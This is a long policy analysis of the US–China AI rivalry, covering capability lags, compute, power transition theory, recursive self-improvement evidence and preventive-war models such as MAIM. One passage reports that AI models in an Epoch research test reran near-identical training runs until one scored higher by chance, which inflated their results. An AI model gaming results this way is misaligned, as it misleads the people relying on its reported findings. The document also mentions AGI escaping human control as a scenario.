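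The gap is widest in private investment, which was 23 times as large in the United States as in China, according to an AI Index figure reported by The Next Web (2026). The ratio exaggerates the difference because much Chinese investment comes through the state. King's College London points to a national venture fund of about $138 billion, though it must also cover semiconductors and quantum computing, and provincial governments run their own funds. Revenue is a useful check because it does not depend on who invests. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic.

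The evidence on how widely each economy uses AI is thin, and nobody has a reliable measure comparing how much work AI does in each. JPMorganChase describes the American strategy as concentrated on the frontier and the Chinese one as increasingly centred on deployment at scale, but a strategy doesn't show how much deployment has happened. China installs more industrial robots than any other country, as Fortune (2026) reports from the AI Index, but many of those robots repeat fixed movements without any advanced AI.

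### How many months behind?

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests models, borrows a method from school examinations. It treats models as students and test problems as exam questions. Each model *i* has an ability θ and each problem *j* a difficulty δ, and the probability that the model solves the problem is

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ)).

CAISI finds the model abilities and problem difficulties that best fit the results of 35 models on 16 sets of problems. A model whose ability equals a problem's difficulty is expected to solve it half the time. CAISI then looks for the date when an American model first reached the level of the newest Chinese one.

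CAISI (2026) used this method to put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the American frontier in April 2026. The model scored 800 on CAISI's scale, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. A difference of 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a problem by ten, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 14 times as high. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that this Chinese model, released in June, matched an OpenAI model from the previous December, which implies a lag of about six months. On hacking tasks, it matched an American model from February, four months earlier.

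CAISI is part of the US government, which is a reason to examine its choice of tests, but it committed to them before seeing DeepSeek's results. On the tests DeepSeek chose, V4 looked level with American models only two months old. CAISI's results differ largely because of problems that developers could not have seen in advance. On PortBench, an unpublished test in which a model rewrites a program in another language, DeepSeek V4 scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. Both scored above 95% on competition mathematics, so those tests can no longer separate them.

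Chinese and American developers both tend to overstate their models' test results. SPAR's *Close, But How Close?* (2026) compared 194 pairs of self-reported and independent scores and found that the self-reported scores were five percentage points higher on average, with no significant difference between the two countries. Kimi K3, a very large model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in July, beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12 of the 35 tests that Moonshot itself published, according to scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026). UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that K3 was well below the latest frontier models at hacking.

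Epoch AI takes a similar approach over a longer period. Its *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many tests into a single scale, and the lag is the time Chinese models take to reach a level that American models have already reached. Every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, and Epoch AI finds an average Chinese lag of seven months, with a range of four to 14. These estimates are imprecise because an error of a few points in a model's score can shift the estimated lag by months. DeepSeek-V3.2, from December 2025, scored 144.6, with a margin of error from 141 to 147 that overlaps with the margin for OpenAI's o3, released that April.

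Stanford's AI Index reached a more dramatic conclusion in April 2026, that the performance gap had "effectively closed" (quoted in Business Today, 2026). The Index relies on Arena, a website where users compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. It gives the gap in points rather than months. In March the best American model had 1,503 points and the best Chinese one 1,464, which news reports turned into a gap of 2.7%. That percentage means little because the scale has no natural zero. If Arena subtracted 1,000 points from every score, the same gap would be 8%. The scores imply that users would prefer the American model about 56% of the time, compared with about 85% in May 2023, when the gap exceeded 300 points.

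So Chinese models have nearly caught up in giving answers that people like but are still well behind on long, unfamiliar tasks. The trend since then is unclear. Bloomberg Intelligence found that the gap fell from 9% to 6% between May and June (reported in *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*, 2026), and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at about 3% in October. In November, Ahmed warned of a lag of up to nine months (*Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, 2026). The percentages have the same weakness as Stanford's. CAISI's estimate of the lag fell from eight months to six between April and June, but its two estimates concern different companies, so the drop is weak evidence that China is catching up.

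### A small gap in models beside a large gap in compute

The United States' sevenfold advantage in compute has not produced a much larger lead, partly because training the best published models takes only a fraction of the chips. Epoch AI estimates that most of the world's AI compute goes to things other than frontier models, and that OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents. China's entire stock is only slightly larger, at about 2 million, but that is enough for several Chinese companies to share and still train competitive models.

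More compute also brings diminishing returns. Epoch AI's index data include rough estimates of the computation that went into each model. Grok 4, an American model from July 2025, took perhaps 120 times as much as Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, released four months later. Grok 4 scored 147.4 on the index and Kimi 145.1. Training methods improved during those four months, and the estimate for Grok is speculative, but the contrast is too large for error to explain.

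Followers can also learn from leaders. In their December essay *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) separate China's homegrown capabilities, which rest on domestic chips, talent and data, from those it derives from the United States. The latter come from smuggled chips, espionage and above all distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. If much of Chinese models' performance comes from distillation, they will stay close behind American models, but passing them will be hard. The lag would then partly measure how quickly knowledge leaks to China rather than what China can do alone.

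Compute matters more once a model exists. A country with more chips can serve more users, run more AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks by themselves) and try more experiments. Tests that score one model on one problem at a time don't measure this. American companies also reserve some of their strongest models for themselves or a few customers, so comparing public releases can understate their lead. In CAISI's July tests, Anthropic's restricted Mythos Preview scored 57% on a test of building software attacks, and GLM-5.2 scored 21%.

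### Chinese models abroad

Most leading Chinese models are open-weight, meaning the developer publishes the numerical settings from training, so anyone can download and run the model. The best American models are mostly closed, and customers can use them only through the developer or an approved cloud company. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average, according to Epoch AI. For many businesses that is close enough, especially if the model is cheap and they can adapt it to their needs.

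How much cheaper Chinese models are depends on which American models they are compared with. *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026) says that Chinese models cost up to 17 times less than American ones on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. It is a Chinese translation, published by 虎嗅网, of a report by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. CAISI compared DeepSeek V4 with an American model of similar ability and found that DeepSeek ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive across seven tests. Much of the larger saving therefore comes from accepting a less capable model, which may still be a sensible choice.

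The think tank fears that foreign users will come to depend on Chinese systems. Bresnick (2026), in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*, argues that the chips and cloud services behind America's lead also help Chinese models spread. But open weights give Beijing limited influence. Developers abroad may build their products around Chinese models and adopt Chinese technical habits, but China cannot switch off a model that someone has already downloaded, whereas an American company can cut off access to a closed one. Chinese AI companies also earn little revenue despite their models' popularity.

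### Primacy, bipolarity or overtaking

Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth argue in "The Myth of Multipolarity" (2023) that the United States is still the only superpower, although its lead has shrunk since the 1990s. They emphasise its worldwide military reach, its alliances and its companies' dominance of high technology. Comparisons of net resources and defence budgets support their argument, and the figures for AI compute support it more strongly than any evidence available when they wrote.

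Øystein Tunsjø argued in *The Return of Bipolarity in World Politics* (2018) that the world was already bipolar, because China had moved far ahead of every state except the United States. Kupchan considers a system bipolar if the top two states are broadly peers and a wide gap separates them from the rest. In his figures, Japan's economy was 34% the size of China's and India's defence budget was 29% of China's. He accepts that the United States is militarily dominant and calls the system asymmetric, but like Lind he does not think bipolarity requires equality.

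Much of this dispute is about definitions. Brooks and Wohlforth look mainly at the gap between first and second place, and Tunsjø at the gap between second and third. Both gaps are large. On general power, the case for bipolarity is stronger. China's output is 63% of America's, far above Lind's median of 27% for past great powers, and it would still be far above that median if China's official statistics overstated output by a third.

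Segal calls the AI world bipolar, citing 40 notable American models in 2024, compared with 15 Chinese and three European ones. But the distribution of compute looks much more like American primacy, since the American share is about seven times China's 10%, and the rest of the world together has 18%.

In "Underestimating China" (2025), the former American officials Kurt Campbell and Rush Doshi make the best case that China is overtaking the United States. They argue that scale decides long contests and that China already has twice America's manufacturing capacity and a far larger shipbuilding industry. Comparisons of GDP at purchasing power parity and of the supply of electricity and researchers also support their argument. It is weakest where scale has not yet overcome a technical barrier, above all in advanced chips.

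Data on defence spending, military operations and economic output would settle much of the disagreement. It would be hard to argue that the United States retains primacy if China's defence budget exceeded half of the American one and its forces began operating regularly far from Asia. To support the claim that China is overtaking the United States, Chinese output would have to reach 80% of American output at market prices, the usual threshold for parity, or approach twice American output when adjusted for purchasing power. AI-driven growth might change either output ratio, though any such effect is still a forecast.

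The most informative figures in AI are Huawei's output relative to Nvidia's and how far Chinese models lag behind American ones on tests that developers have not seen. If Huawei's output were still a few per cent of Nvidia's in 2028 and the lag were still about seven months, compute would matter less than Washington believes. If the lag grew to a year or more, the American lead in chips would be turning into a lead in capability. The clearest sign of overtaking would be a Chinese model at the top of both CAISI's and Epoch AI's scales. Neither organisation had reported one by December 2026.

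## Could AI speed up or reverse the shift in power?

AI could speed up or reverse the shift in power, depending mostly on which country gets faster growth from it and for how long. If AI added one or two percentage points to annual growth in the United States alone, it could delay the date when China overtakes the United States by decades, or prevent it. If both countries got the same gain, but China got it a year later, the date would barely change. By late 2026 AI systems were doing much of the routine work of building new AI, but there was little sign that this was putting American developers too far ahead for China to catch up.

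### How AI enters the theory

In power transition theory, a country's power comes from its population, economic output and political capacity. *An Exploration of AI and Power Transition Theory* proposes studying how AI changes each of these over time. The three are also useful categories for the specific ways AI could affect a country's power.

Productivity belongs under economic capacity and is the simplest channel. If software writes the code and plans the deliveries, the same workforce produces more.

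By replacing workers, AI could both weaken and strengthen China's position. Organski expected very populous countries to lead once they industrialised, because they have so many workers. If machines can do much of the work, China's four-to-one population advantage over the United States matters less. But China is also ageing quickly. United Nations projections show its working-age population shrinking by roughly a quarter between the mid-2020s and 2050, or about 1% a year, so output per worker must grow by 1% a year to keep total output level. If AI made up for the lost workers, it would remove one of the main reasons to expect China's rise to stall.

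Much of the labour shortage will be in factories, on building sites and in care for the old, where chatbots are of little use. *China's Embodied AI* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes a nationwide Chinese effort to combine AI with robots, drones and vehicles. In China this is also seen as a route to artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually defined as AI that performs at a human level across many tasks. Someone has to build, power and repair every robot, so robots would probably arrive more slowly than office software, though China's strength in manufacturing should help.

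AI could raise state capacity, which corresponds to the theory's political component, by helping tax inspectors find hidden income or letting officials run services with fewer staff. In the measure that multiplies GDP by a score for political capacity, a rise in the score from 0.50 to 0.55 adds as much power as 10% more output. AI could also lower the score. If it moves income from wages to company profits, which firms can more easily shift abroad, a government may collect less tax.

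The theory treats military force largely as something a government buys with its other resources, but AI can also improve weapons and hacking directly. In February 2026 OpenAI published *AI and International Security* (Laird, 2026), which draws on interviews with former defence secretaries and national security advisers. The paper predicts that AI's most significant effects will come through the foundations of national power rather than through autonomous weapons or cyber operations. It compares the present to the start of the Cold War, when governments and scientists needed decades and a good deal of luck to work out a new security order.

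### What a few points of growth would do

Suppose the leading economy grows by 2% a year and the challenger by 4%, and the challenger starts at 63% of the leader's output, which is China's position at market prices. The growth rates are round numbers, not forecasts. The number of years until the challenger draws level is

T = ln(1 / 0.63) / ln((1 + c) / (1 + d)),

where c is the challenger's growth rate and d is the leader's. Here that comes to 0.462 / 0.0194, or about 24 years. The table changes one or both growth rates and also gives the time until parity, at 80%.

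| Leader's growth | Challenger's growth | Years to 80% | Years to overtaking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 4% | 12 | 24 |
| 3% | 4% | 25 | 48 |
| 4% | 4% | never | never |
| 2% | 5% | 8 | 16 |
| 2% | 6% | 6 | 12 |
| 4% | 6% | 13 | 24 |

One extra percentage point of growth for the leader delays the overtaking by 24 years, while one extra point for the challenger brings it forward by only eight years. The date depends on the difference between the two growth rates, and halving a small difference doubles the wait. If AI helps both countries equally, as in the last row, the date barely changes.

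These figures assume that the extra growth lasts indefinitely. Computers and the internet lifted American productivity growth by more than a percentage point, but only for about a decade from 1995. If the leader grew one point faster for ten years and then returned to 2%, the overtaking would be delayed by about five years. A head start matters even less if the challenger soon gets the same benefit. If the leader gained two points of growth now and the challenger gained two a year later, the delay would be about a year and a half. An actual overtaking would also depend on prices and exchange rates.

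### Inventing AI or spreading it

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding thinks governments worry too much about who invents a technology first. The standard explanation of how technological revolutions change the ranking of great powers is that a country gets ahead by dominating innovation in a few fast-growing industries and taking monopoly profits from them. Ding (2021) argues in his doctoral thesis that a country instead gets ahead by spreading a general-purpose technology through its whole economy faster than its rivals do. Such a technology, like electricity, keeps improving and has uses almost everywhere, but the gains come late because firms have to reorganise their work and train people.

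Ding gave a rough test for general-purpose technologies in an interview with The Wire China, a magazine about the Chinese economy. If AI is changing the car industry more than the car industry is changing AI, AI is more likely than cars to be a general-purpose technology.

Ding's 2024 book, *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, tests the theory on three industrial revolutions. In the late nineteenth century Germany led the world in chemicals, yet the United States became the leading economy. Ding credits the spread of machine tools and interchangeable parts across American industry, which depended on large numbers of ordinary mechanical engineers. In the 1980s Japan did very well in consumer electronics and memory chips, and many people expected it to overtake the United States. To explain why it didn't, Ding points to the wider use of computers in the American economy. Three revolutions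 are a small sample, and Japan's banking crisis and ageing population also slowed it down. Still, the German and Japanese cases are evidence against the view that leading the newest industry is enough to become the leading economy.

Ding's article *The Rise and Fall of Technological Leadership* (2024) applies the findings to a possible US–China transition. Beijing's official emphasis on deployment fits the theory, but an essay in China Leadership Monitor argues that China has an "AI implementation gap", citing its limited use of earlier information technologies, regulatory obstacles and a shortage of skilled AI practitioners. On a podcast from EIG, an American economic think tank, Ding called China a fast follower and said the belief that it was about to become the leading AI power was an illusion. He based this on a 2023 essay about 26 Chinese language models, so the evidence is old. In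 his theory, being a fast follower is not a great handicap if the technology then reaches ordinary firms, and China's shortage of skilled people is the more serious problem.

AI could break the historical pattern in two ways. First, it could spread faster. Electricity spread slowly partly because factories had to replace machinery and redesign buildings, whereas a company can start using a new model in an afternoon and might even use it to plan the reorganisation. Second, access to AI could be more limited. Factory owners in any country could buy an electric motor, but an American company can keep its best model to itself, and China lacks the chips to run AI for its whole economy.

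### Could a lead in AI feed on itself?

The main argument against Ding is that AI, unlike electricity, can do research to improve itself. Each better model helps its developers build the next one sooner, a process researchers call recursive self-improvement. RAND, an American research organisation, uses the term "decisive economic advantage" for an early lead in AGI that becomes lasting and self-reinforcing. Segal warns that such systems could widen the gap until middle powers can never catch up. He counts both the United States and China among the leaders, however, so his warning does not imply that China would fall behind.

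Faster progress by itself widens the gap in capability but not the gap in time. Suppose two countries follow the same path, with one seven months behind, the average lag Epoch AI finds for Chinese models. If capability doubles once a year, the follower has about two-thirds of the leader's capability. If self-improvement shortens the doubling time to three months, the follower has only a fifth, though it is still seven months behind. The wider gap could matter a lot in a short crisis but would matter much less over twenty years of economic growth, because the follower would soon have everything the leader has now.

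For the delay itself to grow, the leader needs a further advantage, most obviously compute. Automated researchers and their experiments both run on chips. With about seven times as much compute, the United States could run many more of both, and each round of progress might take China longer than it took the United States. Diminishing returns to compute would weaken this effect. Secrecy would also lengthen the delay if it stopped Chinese developers from learning by distillation.

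### Is AI speeding up its own development?

Reports from the leading developers in autumn 2026 give mixed evidence. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, estimates how often its coding agents finish research tasks without human help. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), the rate rose between March and October from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. The estimated rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that some researchers spend $23,000 a day on agents, yet OpenAI still describes humans as central to AI development.

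A doubling in seven months is fast, but success on tasks does not translate directly into faster research. If agents did 46% of all research work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, research would go about 1.9 times as fast (1 / (1 − 0.46)). The true effect is probably smaller, since people must also check the agents' work and wait for experiments to run. For a much larger effect, agents would have to take over the work they currently do worst.

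Google DeepMind has given two different accounts of how much AI is speeding up its progress. In October it reported no significant speed-up, according to Decrypt's "Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet". AI wrote most of the company's production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. In November the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its growing capabilities, according to The News International's "Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases" (2026). The accounts conflict less if progress gets harder as the easy ideas run out, because AI might then be contributing a great deal just to keep the pace steady. A faster release schedule is also weak evidence of faster progress, since a company can release smaller improvements more often.

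*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes Epoch AI's test of whether models could do a whole piece of research. Epoch AI gave two models 3,000 hours of GPU time each and asked them to invent a better way of training a model after its initial training. It compared their results with a method humans had recently invented, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the paper describing that method. On a generous reading, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain, but its method also slowed training, and Epoch AI put the figure at 15% after adjusting for this. Anthropic's Fable 5 produced no real improvement.

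Both models also repeated almost identical training runs until one scored better by chance, and wrote in their notes that this would inflate the results. Two newer models whose training data probably included the human paper did better but still failed to match it, so carrying out a known idea was difficult too. These failures make AI less useful for research because a person has to check every claimed discovery.

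A July study had a similar result. Researchers gave AI agents six days and thousands of dollars' worth of compute to answer the central questions of two unpublished papers, then asked the papers' writers to grade the work. The agents did all the engineering unaided, but the writers rejected both results. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* explains that agents score better on standard tests because those tests mostly use narrow tasks with answers that are easy to check.

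So AI is speeding up many tasks within AI research but cannot yet run the research itself, though that may soon change. Owen and Bye call recent progress exceptionally fast. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), written for the testing organisation METR, reported that the relevant abilities were also getting harder to measure. All of this evidence concerns American companies or their models. If Chinese agents are seven months behind in this work too, they would now be about where OpenAI's were in March, completing around a quarter of the two-to-four-hour tasks.

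### From capability to power

A lead in AI changes the balance of power only if a country can turn it into wealth, influence or military strength. This is a central conclusion of *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a study by Jacob Stokes for the Center for a New American Security, which assumes that AGI exists or is imminent and speculates about what would follow. A country with AGI would still need to find valuable tasks for it and do them more cheaply than by other means, which might sometimes be unworkable. Stokes's argument is close to Ding's but concerns a much more powerful technology.

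The study identifies five ways AGI could shift power. It could raise growth, give one country greater influence over the world's information, create new military capabilities, escape human control, or disrupt politics. Losing control of AGI or suffering a political upheaval could leave the country that built it weaker than before. Another RAND publication similarly subtracts the costs of accidents, misuse and social disruption from AI's benefits, costs that people overlook if they treat AI as simply a race to build AGI first.

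CNAS divides the rivalry into four phases: both countries are pursuing AGI, one is about to reach it, one has it alone, and both have it. Governments may struggle to tell these phases apart, because AGI might arrive gradually or in secret. CNAS concludes that Washington must manage a constant tension between rivalry and the need for some coordination. It also recommends that the United States prepare to reverse-engineer or steal AGI if China gets it first, which makes sense only if a country that comes second can still catch up.

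Jake Sullivan, the US national security adviser from 2021 to 2025, and Tal Feldman describe eight possible worlds in their *Foreign Affairs* essay *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The worlds combine the possible answers to three questions: how hard it is to catch up, whether China is racing for the frontier, and whether AI will reach superintelligence or remain "bounded and jagged", meaning that progress stalls for a while and abilities stay uneven.

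| AI progress | Catching up | If China races | If China does not race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence | Hard | A struggle to reach and secure the frontier first | The United States stands alone at the top |
| Superintelligence | Easy | Superintelligence spreads widely, and resilience matters most | A brief American lead |
| Bounded and jagged | Hard | A grinding innovation race | A comfortable American lead |
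| Bounded and jagged | Easy | A race to commercialise AI and spread it abroad | A contest over deployment, as with 5G mobile networks |

A policy that makes sense in one scenario can be wasteful in another. A public programme to build superintelligence, comparable to the Manhattan Project, might be justified if superintelligence is possible, catching up is hard and China is racing to build it. If AI's capabilities are limited and models are easy to copy, secrecy achieves little, and giving away safe models may be the better way to compete. Sullivan and Feldman advise Washington to choose the scenario it thinks most likely, test each policy against it, and hedge against the worst of the others.

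The matrix is useful because it shows that Ding and his opponents are partly describing different worlds. Ding's argument is strongest in the worlds where AI's capabilities are bounded, while the argument for a self-reinforcing lead requires both that superintelligence is possible and that it is hard to imitate. But the essay is written from an American point of view. It discusses only briefly the possibility that Beijing reaches superintelligence first, and the matrix has no separate world for it. The essay also treats imitation as a single question, although models have so far been much easier to match than the supply of chips.

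Analysts disagree about whether China is racing to build AGI. The American Enterprise Institute's *China's AI Strategy* argues that Beijing puts adoption before AGI. It cites an account of China's annual legislative session in 2024, where most delegates treated AGI as a distant goal, although some had called for a huge national push the year before. The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* uses later evidence, including DeepSeek's success in early 2025, and argues that Beijing wants to pursue AGI and widespread adoption together. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* argues that China has chosen other goals partly because its industry is constrained, which suggests that some developers would race harder if they could. Stokes finds that AGI is rising on Beijing's list of priorities but is not yet its guiding aim.

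China's present behaviour may be a poor guide to what it would do if the United States pulled ahead. Sullivan and Feldman expect that an American breakthrough to superintelligence would lead Beijing to start racing "overnight". Scenarios in which the United States leads and China is not racing could therefore be short-lived, because American success would give China its strongest reason to race.

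## Could fear of losing the AI lead cause a war?

It could, but probably only if one country were about to gain a large, lasting advantage very quickly and its rival noticed in time to act. As of December 2026, neither country was about to gain such an advantage from AI. Both also have nuclear weapons, which make almost any attack a worse choice than falling behind. A more realistic danger is that the rivalry over AI makes it harder to settle a crisis over Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips.

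AI could also reverse which country has a motive for preventive war. In most accounts of the US–China power transition, the United States has that motive because it is the declining state. But the United States leads in AI, and if that lead became decisive, China would be the one expecting to grow weaker.

### The commitment problem

War is destructive, so two governments that agree on who would probably win should be able to avoid fighting by dividing what they are disputing roughly as a war would. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) examines why they sometimes fail. One reason is that each government has an incentive to misstate what it knows about its own strength and resolve. The other is the commitment problem, which arises when a state cannot credibly promise not to use its future strength to demand more. Both the rising and the declining state would like such a promise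 to hold, but as Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* explains, both know it will be worthless once the rising state dominates.

Fearon stresses that the declining state attacks because it fears the peace it will have to accept later, even if it doesn't expect an invasion. It also doesn't have to think its rival is unusually greedy, since any state that becomes stronger can ask for more.

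A simplified version of his model shows how fast power has to shift. Two states divide something worth 1 in every period, such as a year. The declining state would win a war today with probability p, and the winner keeps everything from then on. War also costs the declining state a share c of the stake in every period, win or lose. It values each period at d times the one before, where d is less than 1, so receiving 1 in every period is worth 1 / (1 − d) in total. Fighting now is therefore worth

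(p − c) / (1 − d).

Now suppose that its chance of winning will fall by s next period and stay there. To keep the peace today, the rising state can give up at most the whole of today's stake, which is 1. From the next period on, it will offer only what the declining state could then get by fighting, p − s − c. The best available peace is worth

1 + d(p − s − c) / (1 − d).

War is the better choice if the first amount is larger than the second. Multiplying both by 1 − d and rearranging gives the condition

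d × s > (1 − d)(1 − p + c).

The left side is what the declining state loses by waiting, and the right side is the most compensation that an offer today can provide. With d = 0.9, p = 0.6 and c = 0.2, war follows if s is above about 0.067.

| Fall in the chance of winning | Cost of war | Value of fighting now | Best available peace | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 at once | 0.2 | 4.00 | 3.70 | War |
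| 0.05, then another 0.05 | 0.2 | 4.00 | 4.15 | Peace |
| 0.10 at once | 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | Indifferent |

The first two rows end with the same balance of power, but only the sudden change causes a war. When the shift comes in two steps, the rising state gets a second chance to pay compensation. After the first step, the declining state would get 3.5 from fighting and up to 3.7 from peace, so it accepts again.

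Nuclear weapons would raise the cost of war. At c = 0.5 the threshold rises to 0.10, and a larger fall makes no further difference, because the rising state cannot take more than the whole stake. If c is any higher, the declining state does better by accepting one good period and then losing the whole stake. This holds only if that loss is the worst outcome of peace, so a government that expected peace to end in its own destruction might fight anyway.

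Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, shows more generally that war follows when power shifts by more in one period than the bargaining surplus, which is what remains after each side gets what it could secure by fighting. The threshold depends heavily on who gets that surplus. The rising state takes all of it in the example above, but in one of Powell's versions the declining state makes the offers and keeps the surplus. In that version, if war destroys a fifth of the stake and both states are patient, the declining state attacks only if its chance of winning would otherwise fall by more than 0.25. The numbers in the table therefore illustrate the mechanism but cannot predict what China or the United States would do.

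### What the model leaves out

Both governments in the model know the balance of power and how and when it will change. Real governments have to guess, and one that overestimates its rival's progress may start a war to prevent a shift that would not have happened. The political scientists Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro argued in 2014 that preventive war depends on such uncertainty. If a state could always see its rival trying to gain a decisive weapon, the threat of attack would usually deter the attempt, so wars start over programmes that are hidden or merely suspected. Their main example is the American invasion of Iraq in 2003.

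The shift in power also happens by itself in the model, whereas real states can influence its causes. Fearon notes that a rising state may even want to give away or limit some of its new strength to avoid an attack. European powers once did something similar when a state that gained territory let its rivals take compensating gains. For the same reason, an American government might accept limits on its own AI or share the benefits.

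The model also has only two states, which choose between peace and a war that settles everything. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) examines how smaller wars could draw in the great powers. It counts 61 active conflicts involving at least one state in 2024, the most since records began in 1946. During the Cold War, Washington and Moscow kept such conflicts from becoming a direct war partly because they had hours to decide and could restrain or disown their allies. Autonomous weapons could leave less time to decide or to rein in allies. The paper does not estimate the size of this effect, only its direction. A war that began this way would not require a change in who leads in AI.

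### How well AI fits

Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, describe large and rapid economic shifts in power as exceedingly rare, and ordinary gains from AI are unlikely to cause one. An extra percentage point or two of annual growth can decide which economy is larger in thirty years, but it would hardly change the likely result of a war next year. AI would have to lead quickly to new military capabilities to produce a sudden fall like the one in the table, most plausibly after it had begun to improve itself.

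Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of about seven months, which suggests that China could soon copy most advances. In this theory, a short lead could still be dangerous, because an American government that expected China to catch up would have a reason to use its advantage before losing it, and Beijing would have to take that into account.

*Superintelligence Strategy* describes two levels of advantage that AI might bring. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could overpower its rivals in most conflicts but would still have to fear their nuclear weapons. For example, it might have a cyberweapon that could suddenly disable a country's critical infrastructure. A "strategic monopoly" would remove the nuclear threat as well, perhaps by revealing the position of every missile submarine and mobile launcher or by making missile defences nearly perfect.

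A strategic monopoly would be very hard to achieve. It would have to reduce the expected damage from retaliation to an acceptable level, as Patell and Guest (2026) point out in *Demonstrating Restraint*. Finding most of China's missiles would not be enough if the remaining few could destroy several American cities. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) cite Fearon's argument that countermeasures could defeat such an effort even if it used superintelligence. They agree that the outcome is uncertain but warn that even an unjustified fear of a disarming strike could make a government quicker to use force in a crisis.

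Uncertainty about superintelligence itself makes preventive war less attractive. In the example with c = 0.2, a fall of 0.4 leaves the declining state with nothing more to lose, so a larger fall does no further harm. If the state saw a one-in-ten chance of such a collapse next period, its average loss would be 0.04, which is below the threshold of 0.067. It would attack only if it put the chance above about one in six. Rendall and colleagues think most policymakers are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until they see concrete evidence of it. That would keep their estimates of the risk low, although clear signs of AI rapidly improving itself could raise them quickly.

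The history of nuclear weapons provides a partial test. In the early 1960s the US government seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme. It could see the shift in power coming, and China could not yet retaliate with nuclear weapons, but the United States did not attack, and China tested its first bomb in 1964. The United States did bomb Iran's nuclear programme in 2025, but Iran had no nuclear weapons. If governments have been reluctant to attack even weaker countries to stop a weapon that everyone understood, they should be more reluctant to attack a nuclear power over software. The best counterexample is the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, which Rendall and colleagues cite as a case of Washington risking nuclear war to stop a rival's gain.

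Specialists disagree widely about how likely preventive war is. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong that applies Fearon's theory, argues that the risk is significant in the period before one state reaches superintelligence. Patell and Guest place *Superintelligence Strategy* at the high end of the range and a 2025 RAND study by Zachary Burdette and others at the low end. The historical record favours the lower estimates, but it does not include a technology that might make every other weapon obsolete. The case for the higher estimates depends almost entirely on AI becoming such a technology.

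### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Fear of a rival's AI might also keep the peace, according to *Superintelligence Strategy*, a paper by Dan Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety), Eric Schmidt (a former chief executive of Google) and Alexandr Wang (founder of the data company Scale AI). The paper describes a condition called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which rivals sabotage any state's aggressive bid to dominate through AI. The name imitates mutual assured destruction, in which nuclear powers do not attack each other because each could destroy the other in return.

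If a country builds superintelligence and keeps control of it, its rivals may be at its mercy, and if it loses control, everyone is in danger. Rivals therefore have a reason to stop the project either way. They could secretly degrade the training of a model, openly attack the developer's computers or, as a last resort, fire missiles at its data centres. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think such projects are so easy to sabotage that mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) already describes the position of the AI superpowers. If each government expects sabotage, none will gain by racing ahead.

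To keep the arrangement stable, they also recommend that governments make clear in advance how their responses would escalate, build data centres far from cities and let rivals see enough of what happens inside them. The last two steps would leave each country's most valuable AI projects exposed to attack, so governments may struggle to win domestic support for them.

Sabotage costs much less than war, which makes the threat easier to believe but also makes an attack more tempting. Lowering the cost in the example from 0.2 to 0.05 reduces the threshold from 0.067 to 0.05, so a smaller shift in power would provoke an attack. Even this comparison overstates what sabotage can achieve, since a developer that has kept copies of its model can start again in another data centre.

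MAIM also requires governments to know what their rivals are doing. A satellite can photograph a large data centre but cannot show whether the chips inside are serving customers or training a much more dangerous model. A better training method might leave no outward trace. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons from nuclear history and reports that critics of the analogy often point out that AI is digital, hard to detect and largely in private hands. If Beijing cannot tell whether a project is dangerous, it may attack a harmless one or notice a dangerous one too late.

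Even with perfect information, governments would have to decide how much AI progress by a rival should trigger sabotage. A nuclear test is a clear event, but AI improves gradually. Even when OpenAI's agents doubled their success rate on some research tasks during 2026, there was no obvious moment at which another government should have intervened. Companies use the same chips for commercial services and frontier research, so a low threshold for sabotage would mean attacking much of a rival's technology industry. A high threshold might be useless if progress suddenly became very fast.

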